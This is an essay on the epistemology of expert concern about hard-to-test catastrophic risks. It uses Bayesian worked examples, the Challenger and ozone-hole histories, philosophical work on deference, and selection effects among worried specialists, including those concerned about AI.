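# Whether expert concern about a risk is evidence that the risk is real

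## What it means for concern to be evidence

Expert concern is the judgement, by people who have studied a hazard, that it has a serious chance of causing great harm. With most hazards, outsiders can eventually find out how accurate such judgements are. Engineers load-test bridges, doctors run drug trials, and specialists who repeatedly raised false alarms would become known for it. A few possible catastrophes can't be checked this way, because nobody can safely run the experiment and the harm, if it comes at all, may come only once. People outside the field then have to decide how much the specialists' concern alone should change their own beliefs about the risk. This is a question in epistemology, the study of what makes a belief reasonable.

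Someone in about 1970 who had just heard of *The Population Bomb*, Paul Ehrlich's book on the dangers of population growth, might have noticed how many experts took its fears seriously. Garfinkel (2022), in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, thinks this person could reasonably have given a probability of around 10% to overpopulation being a major threat to human survival. He also thinks hindsight shows it was no such threat. Someone who learns today that most specialists on some other untestable hazard are worried is in roughly the same position, except that they also know earlier specialists worried about things that never happened.

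### Three claims inside one warning

Saying that a risk is real may mean that the catastrophe is possible, that it is probable enough to matter, or that it will happen. People confuse these claims without noticing, which weakens arguments on both sides. Possibility is easy to establish, since a great many disasters break no law of nature. Saying that the catastrophe will happen is a much stronger claim than most worried specialists intend. When experts express concern, they are claiming that the catastrophe is probable enough to matter.

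The Space Shuttle illustrates the difference between calling a catastrophe possible, estimating its probability and predicting it. The philosopher Huw Price (2023, *Big Bang, Low Bar*) recounts that NASA's managers told the commission on the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* that they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. Both groups accepted that a shuttle could be lost, and neither predicted the outcome of any particular flight, but their figures for the probability of a loss differed by a factor of a thousand. If the engineers were right, twenty launches in a row would still all be safe about 82% of the time, so concern can be well founded even when no catastrophe follows. An observer who counted each safe return against the engineers would have been faulting them for an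 outcome that their own estimate made likely.

The middle claim includes a value judgement, because somebody must decide how much probability is enough. Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, a survey of the philosophy of expertise, points out that an epidemiologist who knows how a virus spreads has no special authority on how to balance the risk of infection against disruption to a child's education. Likewise, the specialist best able to judge whether a hazard has a 1% chance of killing millions may be no better than anyone else at judging whether that chance justifies closing down a line of research.

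### From a worried specialist to a probability

Some older work on expertise treated trusting experts as believing things without evidence. Worsnip reports that philosophers have since moved away from this view. A reliable person's statement that something is true is itself evidence for it, and other things being equal, it should make a listener more confident. Probability theory offers a precise way to ask how much more confident.

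The calculation needs two inputs. The prior is the probability that a person gives to a claim before counting the evidence in question. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then takes a simple form when one writes the probabilities as odds (the chance that the claim is true against the chance that it is false):

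posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the prior probability that a certain hazard is real, meaning that it has a serious chance of causing great harm, is 2%. One informed specialist studies the hazard and comes away worried. If such a specialist would worry about 60% of real hazards and 20% of unreal ones, the likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying the prior odds of 2 to 98 by 3 gives posterior odds, the odds after taking the evidence into account, of 6 to 98. This is a probability of 6 out of 104, or about 5.8%.

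Counting cases gives the same result. Among 1,000 hazards that look alike beforehand, 20 are real and 980 are not. The specialist worries about 12 of the real ones and 196 of the others, so 12 of the 208 worries, or about 6%, concern a real hazard. These numbers are invented for illustration, but they show that a single judgement can nearly triple the probability of a claim, here from 2%, and still leave the odds at about 16 to 1 against it.

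The 5.8% is the chance that the hazard is real, not the chance of catastrophe. If a real hazard of this type had a one in ten chance of ending in disaster, and an unreal one had none, the chance of disaster would be a little under 0.6%.

The specialist's concern is evidence only because the specialist is more likely to worry about a real hazard (60%) than an unreal one (20%). If the two were equally likely to cause worry, the ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 2%, however learned and sincere the specialist was. A thermometer stuck at 39 degrees gives no information about fever, even when the patient has one. By the same arithmetic, a specialist's lack of worry after studying the hazard would be evidence against it, and would lower the probability in the example to about 1%. Someone who takes experts' alarm as confirmation but dismisses their calm as complacency is no longer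 learning anything from them.

A rough counterpart to the 2% appears in a comment under Garfinkel's post. The commenter guesses that, of all the ideas that might at first sound like a huge threat to human survival, about 99 in 100 would turn out on further thought to have a probability of 1% or less. Even if the remaining one were certain doom, the initial probability could be no more than 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1, or roughly 2%. The commenter then allows that the continued worry of many people who have thought hard about a risk could easily raise the figure to 10%. Though the commenter does not put it this way, going from 2% to 10% implies a likelihood ratio of about 5.4, meaning that the worry is about 5.4 times as probable if the threat is real as if it is not. The right ratio for a group could be about 5.4, far higher, or hardly higher than for one worried person, depending on how independently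 its members reached their views.

The prior matters at least as much. Garfinkel argues that it matters most for hazards that are hard to analyse, because the available evidence and arguments can move a person only so far from a first impression. It seems to him that some people who worry about artificial intelligence start near 50%, while he and others start low and feel that they must be argued up. If two readers both give an expert's worry a likelihood ratio of 3, one who starts at 50% ends at 75%, and one who starts at 1 in 1,000 ends at 0.3%. Their conclusions differ by a factor of 250, even though they agree on how strong the evidence is. Some disagreements that seem to be about trust in experts may come from different priors instead.

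### Hazards that nobody can try out

A hard-to-test hazard is one that people cannot try out safely and that gives little feedback before it strikes. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg used the term "trans-scientific" for questions that are about matters of fact and can be stated in the language of science, but that science cannot answer. One of his examples was the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident. Analysts estimate it by drawing a tree of possible failures and combining the known failure rates of the parts, and they may arrive at something like 1 in 10 million per reactor per year. Checking that figure directly would require building perhaps 1,000 reactors and running them for 10,000 years, which would produce about one accident if the estimate were right. The analysts also cannot prove that their tree includes every way a reactor might fail.

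Small effects can be as hard to detect as rare ones. Weinberg calculated that an experiment would need about 8 billion mice to establish, at the 95% confidence level, whether 150 millirems of radiation raises their mutation rate by half a per cent. Size can also make testing impractical. Engineers normally build and test a full-scale prototype of a jet engine, but they cannot do so for a huge dam, whose weaknesses might take a century to appear.

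A letter in *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, replied that Weinberg had grouped together questions that science can never answer and questions that it cannot answer yet. The distinction affects how long outsiders will have to rely on specialists' judgement. If a question is unanswerable only because of a gap in present knowledge, research may later replace that judgement with a measurement.

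When a hazard cannot be tested, the usual means of telling good judges from bad ones is unavailable. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who came from opposing camps, agreed on when professional intuition deserves trust. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the professional must have had long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could spot dangerous infections in infants before the blood tests came back positive. Professionals who make long-range judgements get feedback that is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous", which is likely to make them overconfident. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, similarly require feedback to be immediate and accurate, and they add that experience can supply accurate feedback only where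 the task is predictable.

Anyone with a few years of data can estimate the likelihood ratio for a forecaster's storm warnings by comparing how often the forecaster warned before storms with how often before fine weather. This is impossible for catastrophes that have never occurred, because there are no past cases to count. Worsnip observes that a layperson can seldom check an expert's track record without already being something of an expert. When a hazard is hard to test, even the experts have little record to check, so one has to argue for any particular ratio, whether 1.1, 3 or 30.

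This does not show that their concern is worthless. Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and a specialist's worry may rest instead on calculations or tests of components that colleagues can examine. They also found that the same professional is usually skilled at some tasks and unskilled at neighbouring ones. A virologist might know how a pathogen infects cells but have no practice in judging how a society would cope with it. People can feel equally sure about both kinds of task, so their confidence is a poor guide to which ones they are skilled at.

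### What becomes of a warning

When no direct test is available, outsiders often look at what happened after earlier warnings. They need to sort these cases carefully, because a catastrophe can fail to happen for several reasons.

| Fate of the warning | What happened | Does it count against those who gave it? |
|---|---|---|
| Borne out | The harm came as they feared | No, it counts in their favour |
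| Refuted | Later work showed that the hazard did not exist | Yes, the more so the surer they were |
| Scaled down | The hazard existed but was smaller than they feared | In part: they were right that it existed and wrong about its size |
| Averted by action | People acted on the warning and the harm failed to occur | No, since the forecast was of what would happen without action |
| Still undecided | Neither events nor research have settled the matter | Not so far |

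A later correction is a finding or expert judgement that puts a warning in the second or third row. Garfinkel's reading of the overpopulation scare is one. Some corrections do very little harm to the credibility of the people who gave the warning. During the Manhattan Project, physicists discussed whether fusion might ignite the atmosphere, and Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller addressed the question in a report, which the blog post *Don't Worry – It Can't Happen* recalls. Scientists who raise a terrible possibility and then work out themselves whether it can happen have hardly raised a false alarm. Reassurances can also turn out to be wrong. The same post discusses an article, from two years before the project began, that told readers in good faith not to worry about self-sustaining chain reactions in uranium.

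*Challenger* belongs in the first row, but it nearly belonged in the fourth. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the booster rockets' seals, had warned their managers six months before the launch that the seals could fail and cause deaths. On the eve of the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for hours against going ahead. According to Price, the managers at first agreed and formally recommended a delay, then gave way under pressure from NASA, and seven people died. Had the recommendation stood, the shuttle might have flown safely on a warmer day, and someone listing fears that came to nothing could have included the engineers' warning.

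Outcomes can mislead experts as well as their audience. Kahneman and Klein cite the example of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his hunches seemed accurate. Heeding a warning has the opposite effect, because it can prevent the event that would have confirmed the warning.

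Even where nobody acted, the absence of disaster is weaker evidence against a hazard than it appears. The earlier hazard had a 5.8% probability of being real. If real hazards of its type have a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe within a set period, then a period without catastrophe has a 90% chance with a real hazard and is certain without one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.9, and such a period lowers the probability only to about 5.2%. Research that found the feared mechanism to be impossible would lower it to nearly zero. A list of past warnings is informative to the extent that its compiler has established which kind of ending each one had.

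Writers have taken four main positions on how outsiders should treat expert concern. The deference position is that specialists' concern is strong evidence, so outsiders should move a long way towards the specialists' belief. The selection position is that people who already find a hazard alarming are the ones who go on to study it, so their worry is weak evidence about the hazard. Garfinkel takes the later-correction position, that most worries of this kind shrink as understanding improves, though they can be reasonable in the meantime. Price argues for acting on concern even where it is weak evidence, because the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

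## The case for giving expert concern great weight

A chemist who has spent ten years on a reaction knows things about it that a newspaper reader doesn't, such as which experiments failed, which comforting assumption turned out to be false, and how well the usual objections hold up. On Goldman's (2001) account in *Experts*, an expert knows a great deal about both the main questions of a field and the evidence and arguments that colleagues have offered on them. The deference position starts from this gap in knowledge. If specialists have already considered every doubt an outsider can think of and are still worried, those doubts give the outsider little reason to be calm.

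The argument is strongest where experts have looked for fatal flaws. Many frightening ideas have one. For example, the reaction would fizzle out, or the organism would starve. Specialists are the most likely to notice such a flaw, and they often have a motive to look, since whoever finds it earns credit and frees colleagues from a worry. The specialist in the earlier example worried about 60% of real hazards and 20% of unreal ones, which gave a likelihood ratio of 3. If years of criticism exposed the flaw in three quarters of those false worries and left the true ones intact, the specialist would still be worried about only 5% of unreal hazards. The ratio would rise to 12, and a prior of 2% would become about 20% instead of 5.8%.

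That gain depends on the flaw being discoverable. Some flaws show up in a calculation or a safe experiment on one component. Others would show up only in a full-scale trial that nobody dares to run. In that case, years of study remove no false worries, and the ratio stays at 3. Anyone who appeals to long scrutiny of a hazard therefore has to explain how that scrutiny could have found a mistake.

### How far deference should go

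Before deferring to experts, an outsider has to decide who they are. Worsnip contrasts the status conception, which counts anyone the public treats as an authority, with the reliability conception, which requires a record of being right. Experts are easy to find on the first conception but may not deserve trust, while on the second it is reasonable to trust them but hard to identify them. Worsnip suggests a compromise in which people with recognised status count as experts unless there are strong positive reasons to think them unreliable. Specialists who are worried about a risk would then get some initial trust, and anyone who wants to dismiss them would have to say what is wrong with their judgement.

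Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that laypeople should give experts' statements significant weight. Michael Huemer and Linda Zagzebski go further and hold that when a matter has identifiable experts, laypeople should set aside their own assessment and believe what the experts say. For Zagzebski, the expert's word replaces a layperson's other reasons rather than being weighed against them. The usual defence of this view is that people overrate their own judgement, so they would end up with more true beliefs by leaving it out, even if an ideal reasoner might give it a little weight.

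Jennifer Lackey objects that the strong view would oblige people to believe an expert who said something obviously absurd. Worsnip thinks this objection works better against trusting a single expert than against trusting a broad consensus, because it is hard to imagine most real experts in a field agreeing on something absurd. He adds that scientific truths can be very counter-intuitive. Apparent absurdity is an especially poor reason to dismiss warnings about unfamiliar hazards. In 1973, for example, the idea that hairspray could cause skin cancer by damaging the upper atmosphere might well have seemed absurd.

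Experts often disagree. When they do, Huemer recommends that laypeople suspend judgement, because if specialists can't settle a question, other people probably can't either. But a layperson who can't tell which side is right about a hazard has no grounds for treating the danger as absent, and may have to act before the experts agree.

Deference can also harm the group that practises it. Following John Stuart Mill, many philosophers argue that communities get closer to the truth when some members challenge received opinion. Worsnip doubts that this settles what any one person should believe, because a belief can help the community's debate but go against that person's evidence. A community can have useful debate without asking people to believe against their evidence if some members look hard for flaws in a warning while the rest, who lack the training to do so, give it the weight it currently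 deserves.

### Five ways to judge an expert

Goldman considers a layperson who must choose between two rival experts. He lists five kinds of evidence that might help: the rivals' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. The list is relevant to expert concern about a risk because a worried specialist usually has an unworried opponent. Some of the five are more useful than others when the risk is a catastrophe that has never happened.

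In Goldman's view, track records may be the best source of evidence about who is an expert. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. A layperson can't judge today whether the prediction is correct, but anyone there will be able to check it on the day. An astronomer who is repeatedly right about such things proves their expertise to laypeople. With a hard-to-test hazard, laypeople either can never check the predictions or can check them only when it is too late to be useful.

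Even when people can't check experts' claims about a risk, they can give those experts some credit for their record on related questions that can be checked. Goldman argues that if specialists with proven records train or vouch for others, it is reasonable to trust those others too. Virologists who have been right about how viruses infect cells deserve some trust about how a feared new pathogen would infect them, though their record supports only that part of their judgment about the risk.

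Credentials have a similar limit. They show that established members of a field are satisfied with someone's grasp of its methods and basic facts, so they certify only what the field knows how to examine. Many feared catastrophes involve several fields, and no degree covers all of them. Informal reputation is an even rougher guide. Lambright (2005), in *NASA and the Environment*, describes how James McDonald of the University of Arizona told Congress around 1970 that supersonic airliners threatened the ozone layer. McDonald also researched unidentified flying objects, which made his credibility easy to attack. But the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, found enough evidence of a possible problem to justify more research.

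Agreement among experts also adds weight to their concern, but only to the extent that they reached their views independently of one another.

Experts' arguments can help a listener judge a warning even when the experts have no track record and the listener doesn't fully understand the arguments. Goldman distinguishes direct justification, where the listener can see that the premises are true and support the conclusion, from indirect justification, where the listener judges the arguers by how they perform. If one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves most rebuttals unanswered, the listener has some reason to think that the first knows more. Goldman warns that quick, polished replies are weak evidence of expertise, because people can learn to give them. An outsider can apply the indirect test to a warning by listing the main objections and checking whether the worried specialists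 have answered them, and whether critics have replied. The test works only if competent critics have engaged with the specialists' arguments.

Evidence about experts' interests is the easiest for an outsider to assess, because it concerns the experts rather than the hazard. Someone who knows nothing about atmospheric chemistry can still find out who pays a chemist and what the chemist stands to lose.

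### When concern goes against interest

Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may choose to sponsor studies of their more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap is some reason to discount a company's praise for its own drug and to take notice when a company-sponsored study finds fault with one.

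Expert concern works the same way. The table compares three specialists who differ only in what they stand to gain or lose by being worried. Its figures are invented, and the first row repeats the earlier example.

| What concern would mean for the specialist | Worries about real hazards | Worries about unreal hazards | Likelihood ratio | A 2% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gain or loss | 60% | 20% | 3 | 5.8% |
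| Restrictions on their own work | 40% | 5% | 8 | 14% |
| Funds or attention | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 3.2% |

Someone who would lose by worrying needs stronger evidence to start worrying. Strong evidence of danger turns up more often when the danger is real, so requiring it removes a larger share of the false worries (three quarters in the table) than of the true ones (a third). Someone who would gain by worrying needs only weak evidence. The specialist in the last row may be sincere, but their concern is less informative because they would probably have been worried even if the danger were not real.

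The advantage disappears if reluctance has nothing to do with the evidence. Suppose fear for their careers silences half of all worried specialists, whatever they have found. They would then voice concern about 30% of real hazards and 10% of unreal ones, and the ratio would still be 3. Concern that goes against a specialist's interests therefore deserves extra weight when there is reason to believe strong evidence overcame the reluctance, for instance when the specialist changed their mind after a particular result. The same reasoning makes a lack of concern less reassuring when it comes from a specialist with something at stake. If the specialist in the second row studies a hazard and isn't worried, a 2% prior probability that the hazard is real falls to about 1.3%, compared with 1% for the specialist with nothing at stake.

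Scientists have sometimes warned against their own work. In 1974, molecular biologists asked colleagues to pause some recombinant DNA experiments, and fifty years later some biologists who had hoped to build mirror-image cells warned against doing so. Such people give up projects, but they may gain fame or influence over the rules, so an outsider has to weigh what they lost against what they gained.

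Lambright recounts that in 1973 a report commissioned by NASA found that its planned Space Shuttle would release chlorine, which chemists thought could destroy ozone. Congress had cancelled the American supersonic airliner two years earlier, after environmental campaigners attacked it, and NASA's leaders feared similar attacks on the Shuttle. The Johnson Space Center tried to suppress the finding until NASA headquarters overruled it and published the report. By late 1974, NASA was competing to lead a national programme of ozone research. Congress gave it that role the following year, with $7.5 million for research and another $115.5 million for satellites. An outsider had reason to give more weight to the 1973 finding, because it threatened NASA's most important project, whereas later concern about ozone helped to justify a new one.

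### The ozone warning

In mid-1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners, could destroy ozone in the stratosphere. According to Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), the gases drift upwards until energetic ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, and a single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer.

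After hearings that December, Senator Frank Moss concluded that theory pointed to a real problem but few experiments supported it, and that perhaps no more than a hundred people in the world worked on the chemistry of the upper atmosphere. Lambright writes that environmentalists then wanted immediate regulation, while the CFC industry, worth $8 billion and led by DuPont, wanted to wait for research. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants but left refrigerants and other uses alone, because industry said substitutes for those would be harder to find.

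Meanwhile the predicted damage kept changing, and sources disagree about what the original prediction was. The Los Angeles Times' *Studies Renew Anxiety About Fading Ozone* (1986) puts it at an eventual loss of about 20% to 30% of the ozone layer, while Reason puts it at 7% to 13% over a century. The official figures of the early 1980s look like a steep drop from the higher estimate but a more modest revision of the lower one.

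The official estimates of ozone loss also rose before they fell. Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, reports that in 1976 the National Research Council estimated an eventual loss of 7.5%, and that it raised this to 16.5% in its next assessment, with half of the loss expected within 30 years. A British government report replied that scientists understood the process too poorly for such estimates to mean much. The American estimate fell to 5–9% in 1982 and to 2–4% in early 1984. According to Reason, the National Academy of Sciences had by then concluded that total ozone might even increase.

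In 1984, an observer could reasonably have thought the ozone scare was fading. The Reagan administration had put further regulation on hold, and companies that had been considering substitutes for CFCs relaxed. In 1981, the NASA researcher Donald Heath had told the Environmental Protection Agency that satellites showed a 1% loss of global ozone. The agency called his view "mildly suggestive", and he let the matter drop. Robert Watson, who ran NASA's upper-atmosphere research and believed the threat could be serious, sided with industry in 1984 in asking for more research before any further ban.

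The evidence that would change their minds already existed by then. In 1982 a British Antarctic Survey team led by Joseph Farman had measured ozone losses of more than 20% at Halley Bay in Antarctica. Farman distrusted the readings at first and spent two more years gathering data. He also wrote to the NASA scientists who ran an ozone-mapping satellite, asking whether they saw the same thing, and got no reply. They did have strange readings, but blamed faulty instruments because their models predicted a gradual loss. Farman published in *Nature* in May 1985. When NASA re-examined its data, it found that the strange readings all came from over Antarctica in the southern spring, and satellite images showed an ozone hole the size of the continental United States.

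The cause of the ozone loss remained in dispute for longer. The loss came and went with the seasons, so weather was a possible explanation. In 1986 Susan Solomon, an atmospheric scientist at a US government laboratory, led a team of 13 to Antarctica, partly funded by the Chemical Manufacturers Association. She announced that the team suspected a chemical process, and critics replied in print that the evidence fell short of proof. Later research traced the hole mainly to reactions involving chlorine, which came largely from CFCs. By then governments had signed the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to limit these gases.

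The ozone case shows that a danger can remain after official estimates of it have started to shrink. In 1984 research seemed to have scaled down the warning, but within two years events seemed to have borne it out. People retell the case because the warning came true, so it can't show how often such reversals happen.

The ozone case also gives only mixed support for deference. Molina and Rowland were right that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone, but the models of the time did not predict the ozone hole. The low estimate of 1984 also came from experts, and outsiders who deferred to it would have worried too little. They would have done better to take the chemists' mechanism seriously and treat every official percentage as provisional.

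Instruments could measure ozone loss while there was still time to limit it, so experts were able to correct their mistaken reassurance of 1984. If the first detectable sign had been the catastrophe itself, they would have discovered the mistake too late.

### Judging mechanisms without judging odds

Critics of deference reply that an unprecedented catastrophe meets neither of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting professional intuition, a regular environment and prompt feedback. Rae and Alexander (2017) reach a similar conclusion about safety assessment, where analysts routinely ask experts to estimate the chance of major accidents. Their review of research from several disciplines, *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, found no support for the assumption that experts estimate such risks better than other people do.

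Like Weinberg's reactor estimate, the target failure rates in standards for safety-critical systems are too low for anyone to check, so the people who estimate those rates never learn whether they were right. In one experiment that Rae and Alexander describe, even insurance underwriters, who dealt with risks of death at work, judged those risks only slightly better than laypeople. When the answer is unknown until later, experts tend to give narrower ranges than laypeople without being more accurate.

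The evidence against experts is also incomplete. Rae and Alexander discuss an earlier review of eight studies that compared experts' judgements of risk with laypeople's. None of the eight showed how accurate the estimates were. The experts disagreed with one another, which suggests that many of them were wrong, but research of this kind neither proves nor rules out that experts are skilled at judging risk.

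Defenders of deference can accept most of this, because understanding how a disaster would happen is a different task from estimating how often it will. Rae and Alexander think it plausible that experts deserve special standing on local causes they understand well. Engineers can calculate how a fire will spread or how a structure will behave under load by applying known principles to its present state. Feynman made a similar distinction at NASA, where he trusted engineers' analysis but thought "engineering judgement" just meant making up numbers.

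Experts' advantage is greatest where a few physical laws from a single field govern the outcome. Such laws govern how a given rate of carbon dioxide emissions will affect global temperature, but not how governments will respond. Rae and Alexander conclude that experts' agreement about causes should count heavily in planning, but that nobody should treat experts' figures for rare accidents as measurements. The forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong disputes even the modest claim for experts, arguing that a little knowledge of a field improves forecasts but further expertise adds nothing.

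If the modest claim is right, experts can greatly change an outsider's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe without being able to say what that probability is. Suppose that a catastrophe requires a mechanism that works and a chain of accidents and failed defences that sets it off. An outsider gives the mechanism a 10% chance of working, and specialists who have checked it persuade the outsider to raise this to 80%. If the mechanism works, the chance of the chain of accidents is somewhere between 1% and 20%, and nobody can be more precise. The outsider's estimate of the chance of catastrophe therefore rises from between 0.1% and 2% to between 0.8% and 16%. It is eight times higher wherever in the range the truth lies, although the specialists are no better than anyone else at narrowing the range.

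Expert concern usually reaches the public as a single judgement that the danger is serious, which combines how the harm would happen with how likely it is. Outsiders can partly separate the two by asking worried specialists what exactly would happen, what evidence supports each step, and which steps lie outside their field. A microbiologist's reasons for thinking an organism would evade the immune system deserve more deference than the same person's guess about how often laboratories would let it escape.

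## The case for discounting it because worried people choose the field

A microbiologist who has spent ten years studying a dangerous organism may worry about it because of what they learned in that time. They may also have been worried before they began, since a student who finds an organism frightening has a reason to study it that calmer students lack. An outsider who hears the microbiologist speak can't tell whether the worry or the research came first, and people who argue for deferring to experts tend to assume that the research did.

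According to the selection argument, experts' worry often came before their expertise. People already disposed to fear a catastrophe are more likely to study it, stay in the field and get funding for their work. This produces a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people observed have been filtered in a way related to the question. A pollster who asked only gym members whether exercise is enjoyable would get a skewed result, even if they all answered honestly.

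### How a field fills with worried people

Suppose 1,000 scientists have the training to study some hard-to-test hazard. Before looking into it, 50 of them are disposed to worry about it and 950 are not. The subject appeals far more to the worriers, so 20 of the 50 take it up, but only 5 of the 950 do. Of the field's 25 members, 80% were worried before they began, compared with 5% of all 1,000 scientists.

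If the hazard is unreal and nobody changes their mind after studying it, 80% of the field is worried. If the hazard is real and the evidence persuades the rest, 100% is. An outsider who picks one specialist at random is therefore certain to find a worried one if the hazard is real, and 80% likely to if it isn't. Finding one gives a likelihood ratio of 1.25, which raises a prior of 2% to only 2.5%. A newspaper report that most specialists are worried would be accurate in both cases, so it shouldn't change the outsider's estimate at all.

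Nearly all the information comes from the five who entered without prior concern, because the other 20 would worry whatever they found. The five worry only if the hazard is real, so an outsider who could identify them would need to ask just one. Evidence is seldom so decisive. Suppose instead that each of the five would worry about 60% of real hazards and 20% of unreal ones, like the specialist in the earlier example. Worry from one of them is then three times as likely if the hazard is real as if it is not, while worry from a random member of the field is only about 1.1 times as likely.

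In the example so far, studying the hazard never reassures anyone. If it does, what an outsider can infer depends on what the reassured people do next. Suppose that, if the hazard is not real, half of the 20 worried entrants discover this and stop worrying.

| If the hazard is unreal | Share of field worried if real | Share of field worried if unreal | Likelihood ratio | A 2% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
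| Nobody stops worrying | 100% | 80% | 1.25 | 2.5% |
| Ten stop worrying and stay | 100% | 40% | 2.5 | 4.9% |
| Ten stop worrying and leave | 100% | 67% | 1.5 | 3.0% |
| Ten stop worrying and leave, and so do the five who never worried | 100% | 100% | 1 | 2.0% |

People who conclude that a danger is imaginary have good reasons to leave the field, since they have little more to write about it and could work on something else. In the last row, after they leave, everyone remaining in the field believes in a hazard that doesn't exist. A survey of current members would miss the half of the worriers who learned the truth.

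Funding can also select for worried people. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, write that institutions studying human extinction had received hundreds of millions of dollars in philanthropy, and they list as donors a few people with fortunes from technology. By December 2021 the foundation Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on potential risks from artificial intelligence and $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. Even if everyone is honest, a donor who thinks a danger is grave will tend to fund people who agree, and people who think it is imaginary are unlikely to apply.

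The funding figures don't measure how much this filter distorts estimates. Cremer and Kemp call the study of global catastrophes vital and mainly object that the field relies on a narrow set of moral views. Companies that profit from a hazardous product also pay experts, but they have a motive to understate the risk. The makers of CFCs, for example, asked for more research before any ban.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere adds that selection affects arguments too, because people put more effort into finding and spreading arguments for a danger than arguments against it. Someone who fears a catastrophe may write a book about it, while someone who finds the fear silly usually writes about something else. Suppose there are ten good considerations on each side, and researchers have found eight that suggest danger and two that suggest safety. A fair-minded newcomer who reads everything in print will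 lean towards danger, even though the full set of considerations is balanced.

This also weakens the evidence from the five, because they learned about the hazard from the same books. If one-sided reading led them to worry about 70% of real hazards and 40% of unreal ones, the ratio for one of the five would fall from 3 to 1.75. An imbalance in effort matters less when one good argument can settle the question. Physicists who wondered whether fusion might ignite the atmosphere needed one sound calculation, regardless of how many people had been looking for reasons to worry. For a hazard that is hard to test, there may be no such calculation, and readers have to weigh many inconclusive points.

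### The philosophers who study God

*Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz, 2018) compares surveys of belief in God among philosophers of religion, the minority of philosophers who specialise in arguments about God, and among other philosophers. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's survey, 72% of philosophers of religion were theists, compared with 12% of other philosophers. Two later surveys found 73% against 24%, and 61% against 15%. In De Cruz's own survey of 139 philosophers of religion, 61% were theists.

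Anyone who defers to specialists here must count these majorities as strong evidence that God exists. The obvious reply is that believers are more likely to take up the subject, just as people who enjoy sport are more likely to take up the philosophy of sport. When De Cruz asked her respondents why they had specialised, 44% mentioned their religious upbringing, identity or experience, and about a third mentioned philosophical interest.

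She also asked whether their beliefs had changed. Thirty people had changed their minds, and they are the counterparts of the five scientists in the example. Seventeen had gone from religious belief to atheism or agnosticism, often as undergraduates who had just encountered the philosophical objections, and 13 had gone the other way. Only 11 of the 85 theists had ever been atheists or agnostics. If all 30 had kept their original views, the group would have been slightly more religious than it was, so learning can't explain the theist majority in this sample.

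These answers depend on memory, and they come from people who were still in the field, so they leave out any believer who lost both faith and interest in the subject. Still, few studies of worried scientists include a question as useful as De Cruz's question about change.

The believers may still be reasoning well. Philosophers disagree about what people should do on learning that something irrelevant to the truth, such as their parents' religion, helped shape their beliefs. Roger White compares such beliefs to the effects of a pill that makes people believe or disbelieve a claim at random. Miriam Schoenfield and others reply that people with different starting points can sometimes reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence. An outsider doesn't have to settle this dispute, because a specialist's belief may be reasonable and still be poor evidence for other people if the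 specialist would probably have held it anyway.

The parallel fits some hazards better than others. Many people have religious beliefs long before they encounter philosophy, but hardly anyone grows up afraid of a particular chemical reaction. The hundred or so people who worked on the chemistry of the upper atmosphere in 1974 can't have chosen the field because they feared spray cans, since Molina and Rowland had only just described the danger. Selection is a poor explanation for worry among people who entered a field before anyone suspected the hazard. It explains worry much better in a field that exists to study a particular catastrophe, because almost every applicant has already heard an alarming account of it.

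### Why Clancy trusts forecasters over specialists

Clancy (2024) faced a practical version of this problem in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, which examines whether faster science would still be worth having if it also made engineered pandemics more likely. He took his estimates from a tournament in which specialists debated such risks with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. The annual risk of human extinction he derived from the specialists' answers was about 140 times the risk he derived from the superforecasters' answers. If the specialists' figure is right, faster science could easily do more harm than good. Clancy thinks there is about a three in four chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth.

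One of Clancy's reasons is that the participants who were most concerned about artificial intelligence were also more worried about asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural disasters. The most concerned third gave a 0.14% chance that such a disaster would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, while the least concerned third gave 0.01%. People learn nothing about asteroids by studying artificial intelligence, so Clancy infers that general pessimism or optimism influenced the forecasts.

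The correlation can't show which group is biased, but Clancy uses the selection argument to suggest that it is the specialists. Someone who is too pessimistic about catastrophes might well want to learn more about them and so become a specialist, but Clancy sees no reason why people who are too optimistic about catastrophes should enter forecasting tournaments and do well in them. Superforecasters who are too optimistic in general will also see some of their forecasts fail, while a specialist in catastrophes may never get that kind of correction.

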